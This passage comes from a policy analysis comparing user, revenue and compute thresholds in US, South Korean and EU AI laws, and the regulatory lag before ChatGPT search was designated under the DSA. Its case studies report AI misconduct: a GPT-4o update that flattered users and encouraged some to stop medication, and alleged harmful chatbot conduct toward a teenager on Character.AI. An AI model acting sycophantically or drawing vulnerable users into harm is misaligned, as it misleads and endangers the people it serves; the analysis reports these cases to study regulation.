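New York's RAISE Act will use the same two tests from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill defined a large developer by compute. The amendments replaced that definition with California's revenue test, so the fullest duties apply to fewer developers,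 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* goes further than California's law in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and paid a share of that office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list resembles the EU's list of designated services, but companies join it by filing, and one that fails to file when required is in breach from the start and faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

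Both state laws are under threat from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York still signed its amendments three months after the order, and California widened its transparency law six months after that.

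Both states also let their regulators accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions behind the thresholds, and must align them with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### South Korea's count at the end of the year

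South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of its transparency duties apply from launch, including the duty to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI. A size test decides only whether a foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a domestic representative, who answers to the authorities on its behalf. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US government's export agency, lists the alternatives. A company needs a representative if it had any one of the following:

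- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

The user test counts users only from October through December. If a foreign chatbot launches on 1 January 2026 and has a million daily users by February, the test would not require it to have a representative until January 2027, a year after launch.

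It could take twice as long if growth comes late in the year. If the chatbot averages 200,000 daily users in October, 800,000 in November and 1.7 million in December, its three-month average is 900,000, which is below the threshold. The next count covers October to December 2027, so the user test would first require a representative in January 2028, two years after launch and about thirteen months after the chatbot passed a million daily users. A product that was popular only from February to September would never meet the user test. The revenue tests might apply to some of these companies sooner, but they are also based on the previous year.

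South Korea's threshold of a million daily users is higher than it looks next to the EU's, which counts monthly users. At ChatGPT's ratio of monthly to daily users in January 2023, a million daily users would mean almost 8 million monthly users, or about a seventh of South Korea's population, while the EU sets its threshold at a tenth of its population. The ratio varies between products, and ChatGPT's was probably unusually high in its first months, when many people were just trying it out.

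The fine for failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won, about $21,000, according to the law firm Cooley. The government is generally deferring fines for at least the law's first year, except in cases of serious harm.

### Thresholds a developer can meet before launch

The EU's AI Act mainly counts the computation used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Developers estimate the computation themselves and must notify the Commission. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this stricter category after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

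Two of those criteria concern reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It also considers the number of registered end users, for which there is no threshold. A model's reach can therefore bring it into the category, but only through a decision by the Commission. Both counts can include registered users who have stopped using the model, whereas the Digital Markets Act's threshold of 10,000 business users counts only those active during the year.

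A developer can pass these compute thresholds while still training the model. SB 53 also covers a developer that has only begun training but intends to use enough compute. South Korea has safety duties for systems trained with 10^26 operations or more, and a company can also meet that test before launch.

A company can also meet a revenue threshold before it launches an AI product if it earns enough from other business. A search or software company with billions in annual revenue becomes a large frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as it starts training a big enough model. South Korea's test counts total revenue, so a foreign company of that size needs a representative from the day it opens its first AI service there. A start-up that trains an equally powerful model with investors' money has only California's lighter duties until its revenue reaches the threshold.

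Laws with user thresholds apply to a product only after it has launched and gained enough users. The one partial exception is an AI feature added to a service that already has the strictest duties, as when Google added AI Overviews to Search.

California requires its Department of Technology to consider this difference in its yearly review. The department must weigh how well a developer can tell, before it trains or releases a model, whether the law will cover it, with the aim of "allowing earlier determinations if possible". It must also look for definitions that outsiders can verify. These aims may conflict, because a developer knows its training plans long before release, but outsiders can check published revenue more easily than compute.

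### Products that fit the categories badly

A start-up with little revenue might run a free chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU. If the chatbot can search the web, the Digital Services Act would count all 60 million users and ignore the revenue. The Digital Markets Act might eventually apply, because a company can pass its financial test on market value, but the chatbot would also need business users. Under the Californian and New York laws, the start-up would not have the fuller duties, however powerful its model was. A company such as Google would have them even if its chatbot were free, because the whole group's revenue counts.

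Laws about catastrophic risk have less need to count users, because the danger of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon does not depend much on how many people use it. These laws use revenue as a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance, and compute as a proxy for danger. A revenue threshold would be a much worse fit for harms that rise with the number of ordinary users, such as bad medical advice.

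One model can also reach people through many apps. If a developer licenses its model to fifty companies, each with an app that has 2 million users in the EU, the model might reach up to 100 million people, but no single app comes near the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. The Digital Markets Act stops a company from splitting one service into several by using different web domains. But it counts services separately if people use them for different purposes, and it has no rule for adding up the users of unrelated companies that share a model.

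Compute thresholds avoid this problem because they apply to the model itself, wherever people use it. They also leave out the fifty app makers. SB 53 covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, the full 10^26 operations, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model does not become a frontier developer. The AI Act's count of business users comes closest to measuring spread through other companies' products, but it counts a customer with a hundred users the same as one with 10 million.

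California handles the chain of companies differently, by passing on the duties. Under SB 1000, a developer that licenses out its system must tell the licensee about its obligations. If the developer knows that a licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. The developer doesn't have to look for such changes, so this works only for violations it learns about.

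Under the EU's Digital Services Act, micro and small enterprises do not have to publish their user numbers, as the Luxembourg government (2023) explains, though they keep other duties in proportion to their size. EU law defines these enterprises as having fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. A company that gains a large audience before it hires many people may therefore publish no user numbers. The Commission can ask such a company for its figures or rely on other information, but it first has to notice that the company has grown. Once designated, a small company has the same full set of duties as any other designated company.

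The same company would fall far below the financial thresholds of the Digital Markets Act and SB 53. In South Korea, a foreign company with ten employees and a million daily users would need a representative. Since September, California has required even a single programmer who puts an image generator online to mark its output.

The table gives the position in December 2026, except that its third row describes a threshold that no longer applies.

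| Law | What it counts | Period | Who measures | Who decides | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU | Average of the past six months | The company, which publishes a figure at least every six months | The Commission, by designation | Four months after notification |
| EU Digital Markets Act | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, plus €7.5 billion EU turnover or €75 billion market value | User figures for three financial years running; turnover over three years or market value over one | The company, which notifies the Commission within two months | The Commission, within 45 working days of complete information | Six months after designation |
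| California AI Transparency Act, 2 August to 30 September 2026 | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | None stated | The company | Nobody in advance; public lawyers could sue | At once |
| California AI Transparency Act, since 30 September 2026 | Nothing; it covers any generative AI system publicly accessible in California | – | – | Nobody in advance; public lawyers can sue | At launch |
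| California AI Transparency Act, large platforms (as SB 1000 left it) | More than 2 million unique monthly users | Preceding 12 months | The company | Nobody in advance; public lawyers can sue | 1 January 2027, then at once |
| California SB 53, fuller duties | More than 10^26 training operations and $500 million revenue | Total compute for the model; revenue in the preceding calendar year | The company | Nobody in advance | As soon as it meets both tests |
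| New York RAISE Act, fuller duties | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | The company, which files a disclosure statement | Nobody in advance; a state office lists those that file | 1 January 2027, then as soon as it meets both tests |
| South Korea AI Basic Act, domestic representative | 1 trillion won total revenue, 10 billion won AI revenue, or 1 million daily users | Revenue in the previous year; users averaged over its last three months | The company | Nobody in advance; the science ministry can fine | From the following year, with fines generally deferred during 2026 |
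| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 training operations; reach is a further criterion | Total compute for the model | The company, which notifies the Commission | Presumed from compute; otherwise the Commission | No fixed waiting period |

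## The delay between reaching a threshold and owing the duties

Premise 2 is that duties tied to scale start long after a product reaches mass use. ChatGPT's search function in the EU is the best-documented test, because the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires OpenAI to publish its user numbers there. According to these figures, the service passed the DSA's threshold of 45 million users in the spring of 2025. The DSA's strictest duties start for it around the start of January 2027, about 20 months later.

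### The user figures

OpenAI has published five averages, each covering six months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two, and Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, give the third. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the fourth is on the Commission's list of designated services, and The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* gives the period it covers. The latest is on OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The doubling times in the table assume steady growth from each figure to the next.

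| Six months ending | Average monthly users in the EU | Multiple of the threshold | Doubling time since the previous figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.25 | – | The Decoder |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 | 2.6 months | The Decoder |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 | 3.9 months | Lorente and Gardhouse |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 | 15 months | PPC Land; The Next Web |
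| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 | 27 months | OpenAI |

These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the counting method. They also leave out people who use ChatGPT without its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe search users as only part of ChatGPT's EU audience. ChatGPT as a whole probably passed 45 million EU users earlier, but OpenAI's page gives no figure for it.

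The search function passed the threshold between the second and third figures. If the average grew at a steady exponential rate from 31 March to 30 September 2025, which is 183 days, the number of days it took to reach 45 million was

183 × ln(45 ÷ 41.3) ÷ ln(120.4 ÷ 41.3) = 183 × 0.086 ÷ 1.070 ≈ 15

where ln is the natural logarithm. That puts the crossing around 15 April 2025. Growth was surely not perfectly steady, but the assumption makes little difference because the March figure was already so close to the threshold. A straight line between the two figures gives 9 April.

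### Twenty months, step by step

Regulatory lag is the time between a product passing a threshold and having to comply with the duties. For ChatGPT search, it consists of the wait for the next published figure, the wait for the Commission's decision, and a grace period. The figure must be a six-month average, which also made ChatGPT search pass the threshold later.

When a user count is rising, its six-month average is lower than the latest month's count. If the count doubles about every four months, the latest month is about one and a half times the average. When the average reached 45 million in mid-April 2025, the latest monthly count was therefore probably close to 70 million, and it had passed 45 million around early February. Averaging added a little over two months to the 20 months. It is meant to keep a brief surge from triggering the duties, but in this case the new users stayed.

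OpenAI published a figure above the threshold six months after ChatGPT search crossed it. The spring figure fell just short because it covered the period to 31 March, about two weeks before the crossing. The next period ended on 30 September, and OpenAI published the result on 21 October 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *OpenAI inches toward seeing ChatGPT regulated under EU digital rulebook*. Producing the figure took only three weeks. The rest of the delay was a wait for the reporting period to end, and it was close to the longest that a six-month cycle allows because the crossing came so soon after the previous period closed.

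The Commission then took a little over ten months to designate the service. On 22 October 2025 a spokesperson said that an assessment had begun and that the Commission would have to decide case by case (Euronews, 2025). Bertuzzi wrote at the time that designation could still take a few weeks. When OpenAI published its next figure, 159.1 million, on 27 April 2026, the Commission was still assessing the service (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). In July the Commission signalled that it meant to act as soon as August, and it designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026.

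The last step is the four-month grace period, and sources disagree about when it ends. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) give the end of November, which would be only three months after 31 August. PPC Land gives the end of December. The European Commission, which supervises the duties, gives January 2027, which is consistent with four months from 31 August.

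Publication, designation and the grace period add up to about 20 months. Half of that was the wait for the Commission's decision.

### How far the service outgrew the threshold

Overshoot is the number of users when the duties start, divided by the threshold. If a product keeps growing at the same exponential rate, its users when the duties start are

threshold × 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

and the overshoot is the second factor. A product that doubles every three months and waits six months for its duties would have an overshoot of 4.

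For ChatGPT search, the lag was about 20.5 months, and the doubling time when it crossed the threshold was 3.9 months. The formula gives an overshoot of about 38 times the threshold, or 1.7 billion users in the EU, which is nearly four times the EU's population.

The error comes from assuming that the doubling time stays the same throughout the lag, when growth slows as a product runs out of new people to attract. Two more doublings after September 2025 would have taken ChatGPT search past Google Search, which most people online already use and which has a declared 364 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land. By the summer of 2026, ChatGPT search's doubling time had lengthened to 27 months. The real overshoot was 4.1 on the latest figure. If the average keeps growing at its latest pace, it will be about 200 million at the start of January 2027, an overshoot of about 4.5.

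The formula is much more accurate over a few months, and it shows that even a short delay lets a fast-growing product grow well past a threshold. If OpenAI had published its figure on the day ChatGPT search reached 45 million users, and the Commission had designated the service the same day, it would still have grown to about 92 million users during the four-month grace period, roughly twice the threshold.

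The slowdown also means that shortening a long lag does little to reduce the overshoot. If the duties had started six months sooner, in mid-2026, the average would have been about 172 million instead of 200 million. A regulator who wants the duties to start while a product is still near the threshold has to act within the first few months. Still, the earlier start would have protected more than 170 million people for those six months.

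### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The DSA's strictest tier covers only online platforms and search engines, so the Commission had to decide whether ChatGPT was either one. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" by entering a query on any subject and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits this definition fairly well when it searches the web and writes an answer with links.

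Vermeulen and Lemoine, who work at AWO, a Brussels agency that advises on technology policy, had made this argument in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. Their paper set out several ways the Commission could designate the service. EU legislators later said in a recital of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that guides how people read the law, that a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single answer could be an online search engine. The legal question therefore already had a likely answer when ChatGPT search passed the threshold.

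Deciding who counts as a user is harder. For the threshold, the DSA counts people who submit a query and see information from a search engine's index, its organized store of web pages, in response. ChatGPT relies partly on outside search providers' indexes when it searches the web, but it uses no index when it answers from what its model learned in training.

Lorente and Gardhouse, researchers at The Future Society, still want to count every ChatGPT user, for two reasons. The first is that language models retrieve some facts from their internal parameters in ways that resemble looking them up. Accepting this argument would make almost any language model a search engine, even one with no access to the web, which is a very broad reading of "all websites". The second reason is better. ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, so users often can't predict whether a question will trigger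 a search, and dividing them into two groups on that basis would be artificial.

Other scholars doubted that the DSA covered chatbots at all, since it regulates intermediaries for other people's material. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that chatbot users request information but hardly supply any, because the model writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse agree that the model's answers fall outside the definition of a hosting service, but point out that users do supply their prompts, which ChatGPT stores. Paying users can also build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents, and publish them for anyone with an account to use.

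On this view, ChatGPT is partly an online platform as well as a search engine, and OpenAI should assess the risks of both. The argument about custom GPTs is persuasive, because publishing one is much like publishing an app in a store. But it is still unclear whether the platform part is large enough for the strictest tier, because OpenAI has not published how many people in the EU use custom GPTs.

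In *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi urged the Commission to look at what the service does instead of how it works. They noted that the Commission had taken a "functional approach" to another of the Act's definitions when it fined the social network X in December 2025. They also acknowledged that no court had yet interpreted the definition of a search engine for generative AI, so the Commission had some reason to prepare its decision carefully. They put compliance costs for a large platform at between $150 million and €260 million a year, and a company facing such costs might well challenge a weak decision in court.

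In its brief published reasoning, the European Commission said that ChatGPT can respond to prompts "including by searching the web", which makes it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. A Commission source had earlier told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is on X (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

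The Commission calls a service "hybrid" when one part of it fits a category in the Act and other parts may not. It also used the word for WhatsApp, whose Channels feature lets people broadcast to the public while its private messages fall outside the definition of a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse use "hybrid" for a mixture of search engine and platform, but the Commission did not adopt that classification.

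The Commission has therefore not fully settled whether live search is a separate service or part of ChatGPT as a whole, a question that Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* called central in 2025. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, yet most people use ChatGPT for conversations that may never involve a web search. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a system related to search. If OpenAI does not have to, the strictest duties will start in January 2027 for web searches only. Someone who confides in ChatGPT for hours without triggering a search would still be outside those duties, with no date set for them to apply.

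### How much of the delay the legal question caused

Other designations suggest that the Commission takes roughly two months when the category is clear. It designated its first 19 services in April 2023, about two months after they had to publish their user numbers (Lacourt 2023, *DSA*). Shein also waited about two months.

WhatsApp is the closest parallel to ChatGPT. It reported 46.8 million users on 14 February 2025 (Reuters, *WhatsApp faces EU tech rules after reaching very large platform status*, 2025). The European Commission designated it a Very Large Online Platform more than eleven months later (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026).

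The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT, but neither raised a comparable question. Reddit, a discussion site, and Roblox, where people make games and play each other's, both let users publish to the public, which makes them online platforms. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes their designations as following "familiar logic". According to Newman (2026), *Roblox may be designated by European Commission*, Roblox reported 48 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to 13 February 2026, and by 2 March reporters already expected its designation. Reddit had 57.2 million users on the Commission's list, but the announcement does not give the date when it first reported more than 45 million, so Reddit cannot be used to measure the delay.

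| Service | Published a figure above 45 million | Designated | Time between | Doubt about the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 19 services | By 17 February 2023 | 25 April 2023 | About 2 months | Little |
| Shein | February 2024 | April 2024 | About 2 months | Little |
| WhatsApp | 14 February 2025 | 26 January 2026 | About 11 months | Only Channels is public |
| ChatGPT | 21 October 2025 | 31 August 2026 | About 10 months | Whether a chatbot is a search engine |
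| Roblox | Probably by early March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | About 6 months | Little |

The two hybrid services waited longest to be designated. If the Commission had designated ChatGPT as quickly as Shein, it would have done so in December 2025, about eight months sooner. If Roblox is the better comparison, the legal question added only about four months.

The six-month delay for Roblox is hard to interpret, though. Roblox was only slightly over the threshold, with 48 million users according to its own page and 46.6 million according to the Commission's list, so officials may have wanted to check the numbers. The Commission may also have held back the designation to announce all three services together, in which case the legal question about ChatGPT delayed Roblox too.

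The question of how to classify ChatGPT probably accounts for less than eight months of the delay. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the Commission and OpenAI had both treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act's general duties since 2024. Officials may have spent some of the time deciding how much of ChatGPT to cover, drafting a decision that would survive a court challenge, or working on other cases.

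Politics may also have contributed to the delay. The Verfassungsblog article describes political pressure at the time, including visa bans that the United States imposed on Europeans involved in technology regulation and preparations for a trade investigation. It also describes the Commission's dual role as a political body and the Act's enforcer as a weakness. That concern is fair, but it is weak evidence that politics caused this delay, because the Commission fined X and designated WhatsApp, both American services, during the same months.

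The threshold rule would have caused a long delay even without legal doubt. If the decision had taken two months, ChatGPT's duties would have started in late April 2026, about a year after it crossed the threshold. Its average number of users was then about 162 million, already 3.6 times the threshold. The legal question accounts for at most eight of the 20 months and about 40 million of the extra users. The six-month reporting cycle, a routine decision and the grace period account for the rest.

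The delay should be shorter for the next chatbot with web search, because the Commission has now said how it classifies such a service. It would still be about seven months if the chatbot passed the threshold just before a reporting period ended, and about thirteen months if it passed just afterwards. Both estimates assume that the Commission decides in two months and that the company publishes its figures as promptly as OpenAI did.

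Premise 2 is therefore true for ChatGPT search, and probably for any product that grows as fast. The delay matters much less for products that grow more slowly. Roblox may have waited as long as ChatGPT did, but with 46.6 million users its overshoot is 1.04, and relatively few people joined during the delay. A service that close to the threshold may even drop out of the tier. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a video-chat site, in May 2025, and the site's additional duties lapsed four months later.

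### The law that applied in the meantime

The DSA's general duties for search engines already applied to ChatGPT during these 20 months. OpenAI lists a contact point for authorities and another for users, a form for reporting illegal content, and transparency reports on how it moderates content. Its user figures exist only because of these duties, so the threshold rule depends on an obligation that applies to services well below the threshold.

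National regulators can enforce the general duties before designation. In January 2026, seven months before the Commission designated Roblox, the Dutch consumer authority opened an investigation into whether Roblox protected children well enough, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It relied on a rule requiring every online platform open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The rule covers platforms but not search engines, so regulators could use it against Roblox but not against ChatGPT, unless they accepted the argument that custom GPTs make ChatGPT a platform too.

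EU data protection law also applied throughout, with the Irish Data Protection Commission as the lead authority for OpenAI. The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply about four months after ChatGPT search passed the threshold, though the European Commission could not yet enforce them. Burges Salmon lists risk management, transparency and technical documentation among the duties OpenAI may have under that Act, depending on how its models are classified.

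These laws partly overlapped with the DSA's strictest tier. Data protection law limits what a company does with personal information, for example, and a model developer's risk management may well reduce harm to people who use the model through ChatGPT. But the strictest tier adds duties that OpenAI did not have under the DSA's general rules. A designated service must repeat its risk assessment every year and before launching features that could have a critical effect on the risks, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. It must also pay for independent audits and give vetted researchers access to its data.

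OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to users of its free and cheapest plans in Europe in August 2026, a few weeks before the designation. A designated service must keep a public archive of its ads, including who paid for them and whom they targeted, so that outsiders can check them, but OpenAI does not have to provide one until January 2027. Researchers therefore have no such archive for at least the first four months of these ads, when mistakes are perhaps most likely.

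Enforcement can add years to the delay. The Commission designated Temu on 31 May 2024, opened proceedings in October 2024, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. If the Commission brought a case against OpenAI on the same timetable from designation, a fine would come in late summer 2028, more than three years after ChatGPT search passed the threshold.

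## Which harms arrive before a product is large

ChatGPT's search function will have spent about 20 months above the EU threshold by the time the strictest duties start. Whether that delay matters depends on whether serious harm occurs in the meantime (premise 3) and whether the duties would have reduced it (premise 4). Both premises are easier to judge if we separate harms by how they depend on the number of users.

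### How harm depends on the number of users

Per-user harm happens to one person at a time, so it begins while a product is small and grows with use, as in McKenna and Hartzog's "scale is more". It can also affect people who don't use the product. For example, nudification tools, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, mostly harm people who have never used them.

Harm from reach arises only because a great many people use the same model. Capability harm, such as help with building a biological weapon, depends on what a model can do, even if few people use it.

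*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of harm from reach. The EU's Joint Research Centre published the study, which is by outside experts, without adopting their views. Its argument starts from the influence chat assistants have on what information people see and how it is framed. The effect on one person may be trivial, but the same slant repeated across millions of conversations could change what a society believes. The study's examples include a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, one that repeats gender stereotypes in creative writing, and one that treats American customs as the norm. Any reasonably capable model can have such biases, so a mediocre model with millions of users poses more of this risk than a brilliant one with a few thousand.

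Röttger and colleagues consider harms from reach less severe than capability harms, because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now", since people already use these models very widely. Experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic harms are. Harms from reach can also occur without a malicious user, because they come from ordinary questions and answers.

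This argument is based on how the models work, and the study does not measure any change in opinion. A bias in a widely used model presumably has some effect, but the effect could be too small to matter. If a slanted chatbot changes the vote of one user in a thousand, it changes 100 votes with 100,000 users and 45,000 with 45 million. Because those votes all move in the same direction, 45,000 could decide a close election. If the rate is one in a million, a chatbot with 45 million users changes 45 votes.

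When harm comes from a product having many users, the delay between crossing a user threshold and coming under stricter rules matters more than the level of the threshold. Poland, the Netherlands, Czechia and Hungary all held national elections while ChatGPT search had more than 45 million EU users but was outside the strictest tier of rules. It is unknown whether ChatGPT affected any of those votes, partly because the duty to give vetted researchers access to data had not yet started.

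It is also uncertain how much the duties would help. Röttger and colleagues checked whether the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models would reduce harm from reach, using a draft of the code of practice that spells those duties out. The four risks the draft singled out were all capability risks, and it treated bias and threats to democracy as secondary. But most of the duties were general enough to cover bias, since a developer could include bias tests in the report it must write on each model. The DSA's strictest tier fits better, because its risk assessments have to cover elections.

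Premise 3 is true almost by definition for capability harm, because one user is enough to cause it. This supports input triggers, or duties that start before release. It doesn't support a lower user threshold, because any threshold above one user would be too high.

### A companion chatbot and a death in Florida

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. People may talk to them for hours and confide in them, so they are an obvious place to look for serious harm per user. One of the best-documented cases involves Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022 and lets users create characters and chat with them.

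Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. According to her complaint, her son began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and became withdrawn and dependent on it. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. Garcia alleged that the company had offered a dangerous product to children without proper safeguards, that its characters had drawn him into sexual conversations, and that the service had not directed him to help when he wrote about suicide.

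The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead and accepted that the law on defective products could apply to the app's design. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

More than 20 million people used Character.AI at the time of the lawsuit, The New York Times reported. Even if all of them had lived in the EU, the service would have had less than half the users needed for the DSA's strictest tier. According to news reports, the app was downloaded more than 1.7 million times in its first week in May 2023. A much lower threshold of a million users, like the one California briefly had for its transparency law, would therefore probably have covered the service nine months before the boy died.

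Character.AI had no specific duties in February 2024 because neither Florida nor the federal government had a law on companion chatbots, not because of a user threshold. New York's law on them took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither has a user threshold, so the duties apply from a product's launch, but they took effect more than three years after Character.AI launched.

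A similar duty in Florida in 2023 would have addressed one of Garcia's main complaints. It would not have been hard to meet, since by October 2024 the company had added a message directing users who typed certain phrases about self-harm to a suicide prevention line. Nobody can know whether such a message would have saved this boy, or tell from one case how many deaths the duty would prevent among millions of users.

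In November 2025 the company made a much bigger change, barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced several lawsuits, heavy publicity and new legislation, and the available evidence does not show how much each influenced the decision. Garcia's lawsuit relied on ordinary liability law, which applies to products of any size, but a court can act under it only after someone has been hurt.

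### A faulty update to ChatGPT

A single update can also make an already large product more harmful. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, praising poor ideas and agreeing with users' doubts and angry impulses. Some users posted examples in which it encouraged them to stop taking medication.

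A week later, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The company had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

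OpenAI's usual tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy, because none of them specifically tested for it. The model scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results looked good.

Complaints spread on social media over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded from its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The faulty model was in full use for about three or four days. OpenAI acknowledged risks involving mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior, but did not estimate how many people the update harmed. The case confirms that a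 fault can reach a huge audience within days, but premise 3 also requires serious harm.

Few legal duties fitted the problem:

- The DSA's strictest tier did not apply, although ChatGPT search had probably passed 45 million EU users about ten days before the update.
- The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.
- The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation had applied since February 2025 to systems of any size, but it concerns deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, and authorities could not impose fines under it until August.
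- EU consumer and data protection law applied throughout, but neither requires a company to test a chatbot's personality before changing it.

Starting the DSA's strictest duties earlier would probably not have changed the outcome. Even if they had applied from the day ChatGPT search reached the threshold, OpenAI would have had to assess the update in advance only if it counted as a new feature with a critical effect on risk. No authority has decided whether a change in a model's manner counts. It is also unclear whether the duties cover conversations without a web search.

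A launch duty to assess each major update might have helped, depending on what the assessment measured. OpenAI did test the model, and users in the test liked being flattered, so an assessment based on the same measures would have approved the update. A rule that a company must resolve its testers' objections in writing would have been more likely to help, because OpenAI's testers had noticed the problem. Sycophancy was also a known fault of language models, so a test for it was an obvious one to include. OpenAI afterwards said it would add such tests and would block a release over concerns about a model's behavior, even when its test metrics were favorable. It made those changes voluntarily, and no law requires it to keep them.

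Faster enforcement could not have made much difference, as OpenAI withdrew the update before a regulator could have opened a case.

### Grok's images on X

The social network X has been in the EU's strictest tier since April 2023. It has offered Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). This is the hardest case for premise 4, because the duties that an earlier trigger would have brought were already in force when Grok began producing sexualized images of real people in large numbers.

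Users of X could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph and post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post.

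Two groups have estimated how many of the images were sexualized. For The New York Times, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women in a set of 525,000 and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted 12,995 sexualized images of adults and children in a random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January, which implies about 3 million in total.

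The group's definition was broad and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither estimate shows how many of the pictures were of real people who had not consented, so the number of victims is unknown. The group also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 overall. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Even the lowest of these figures would mean very serious harm. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

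Regulators reacted quickly by their usual standards, but most of the images already existed by the time they opened formal cases.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Musk's post; the surge begins |
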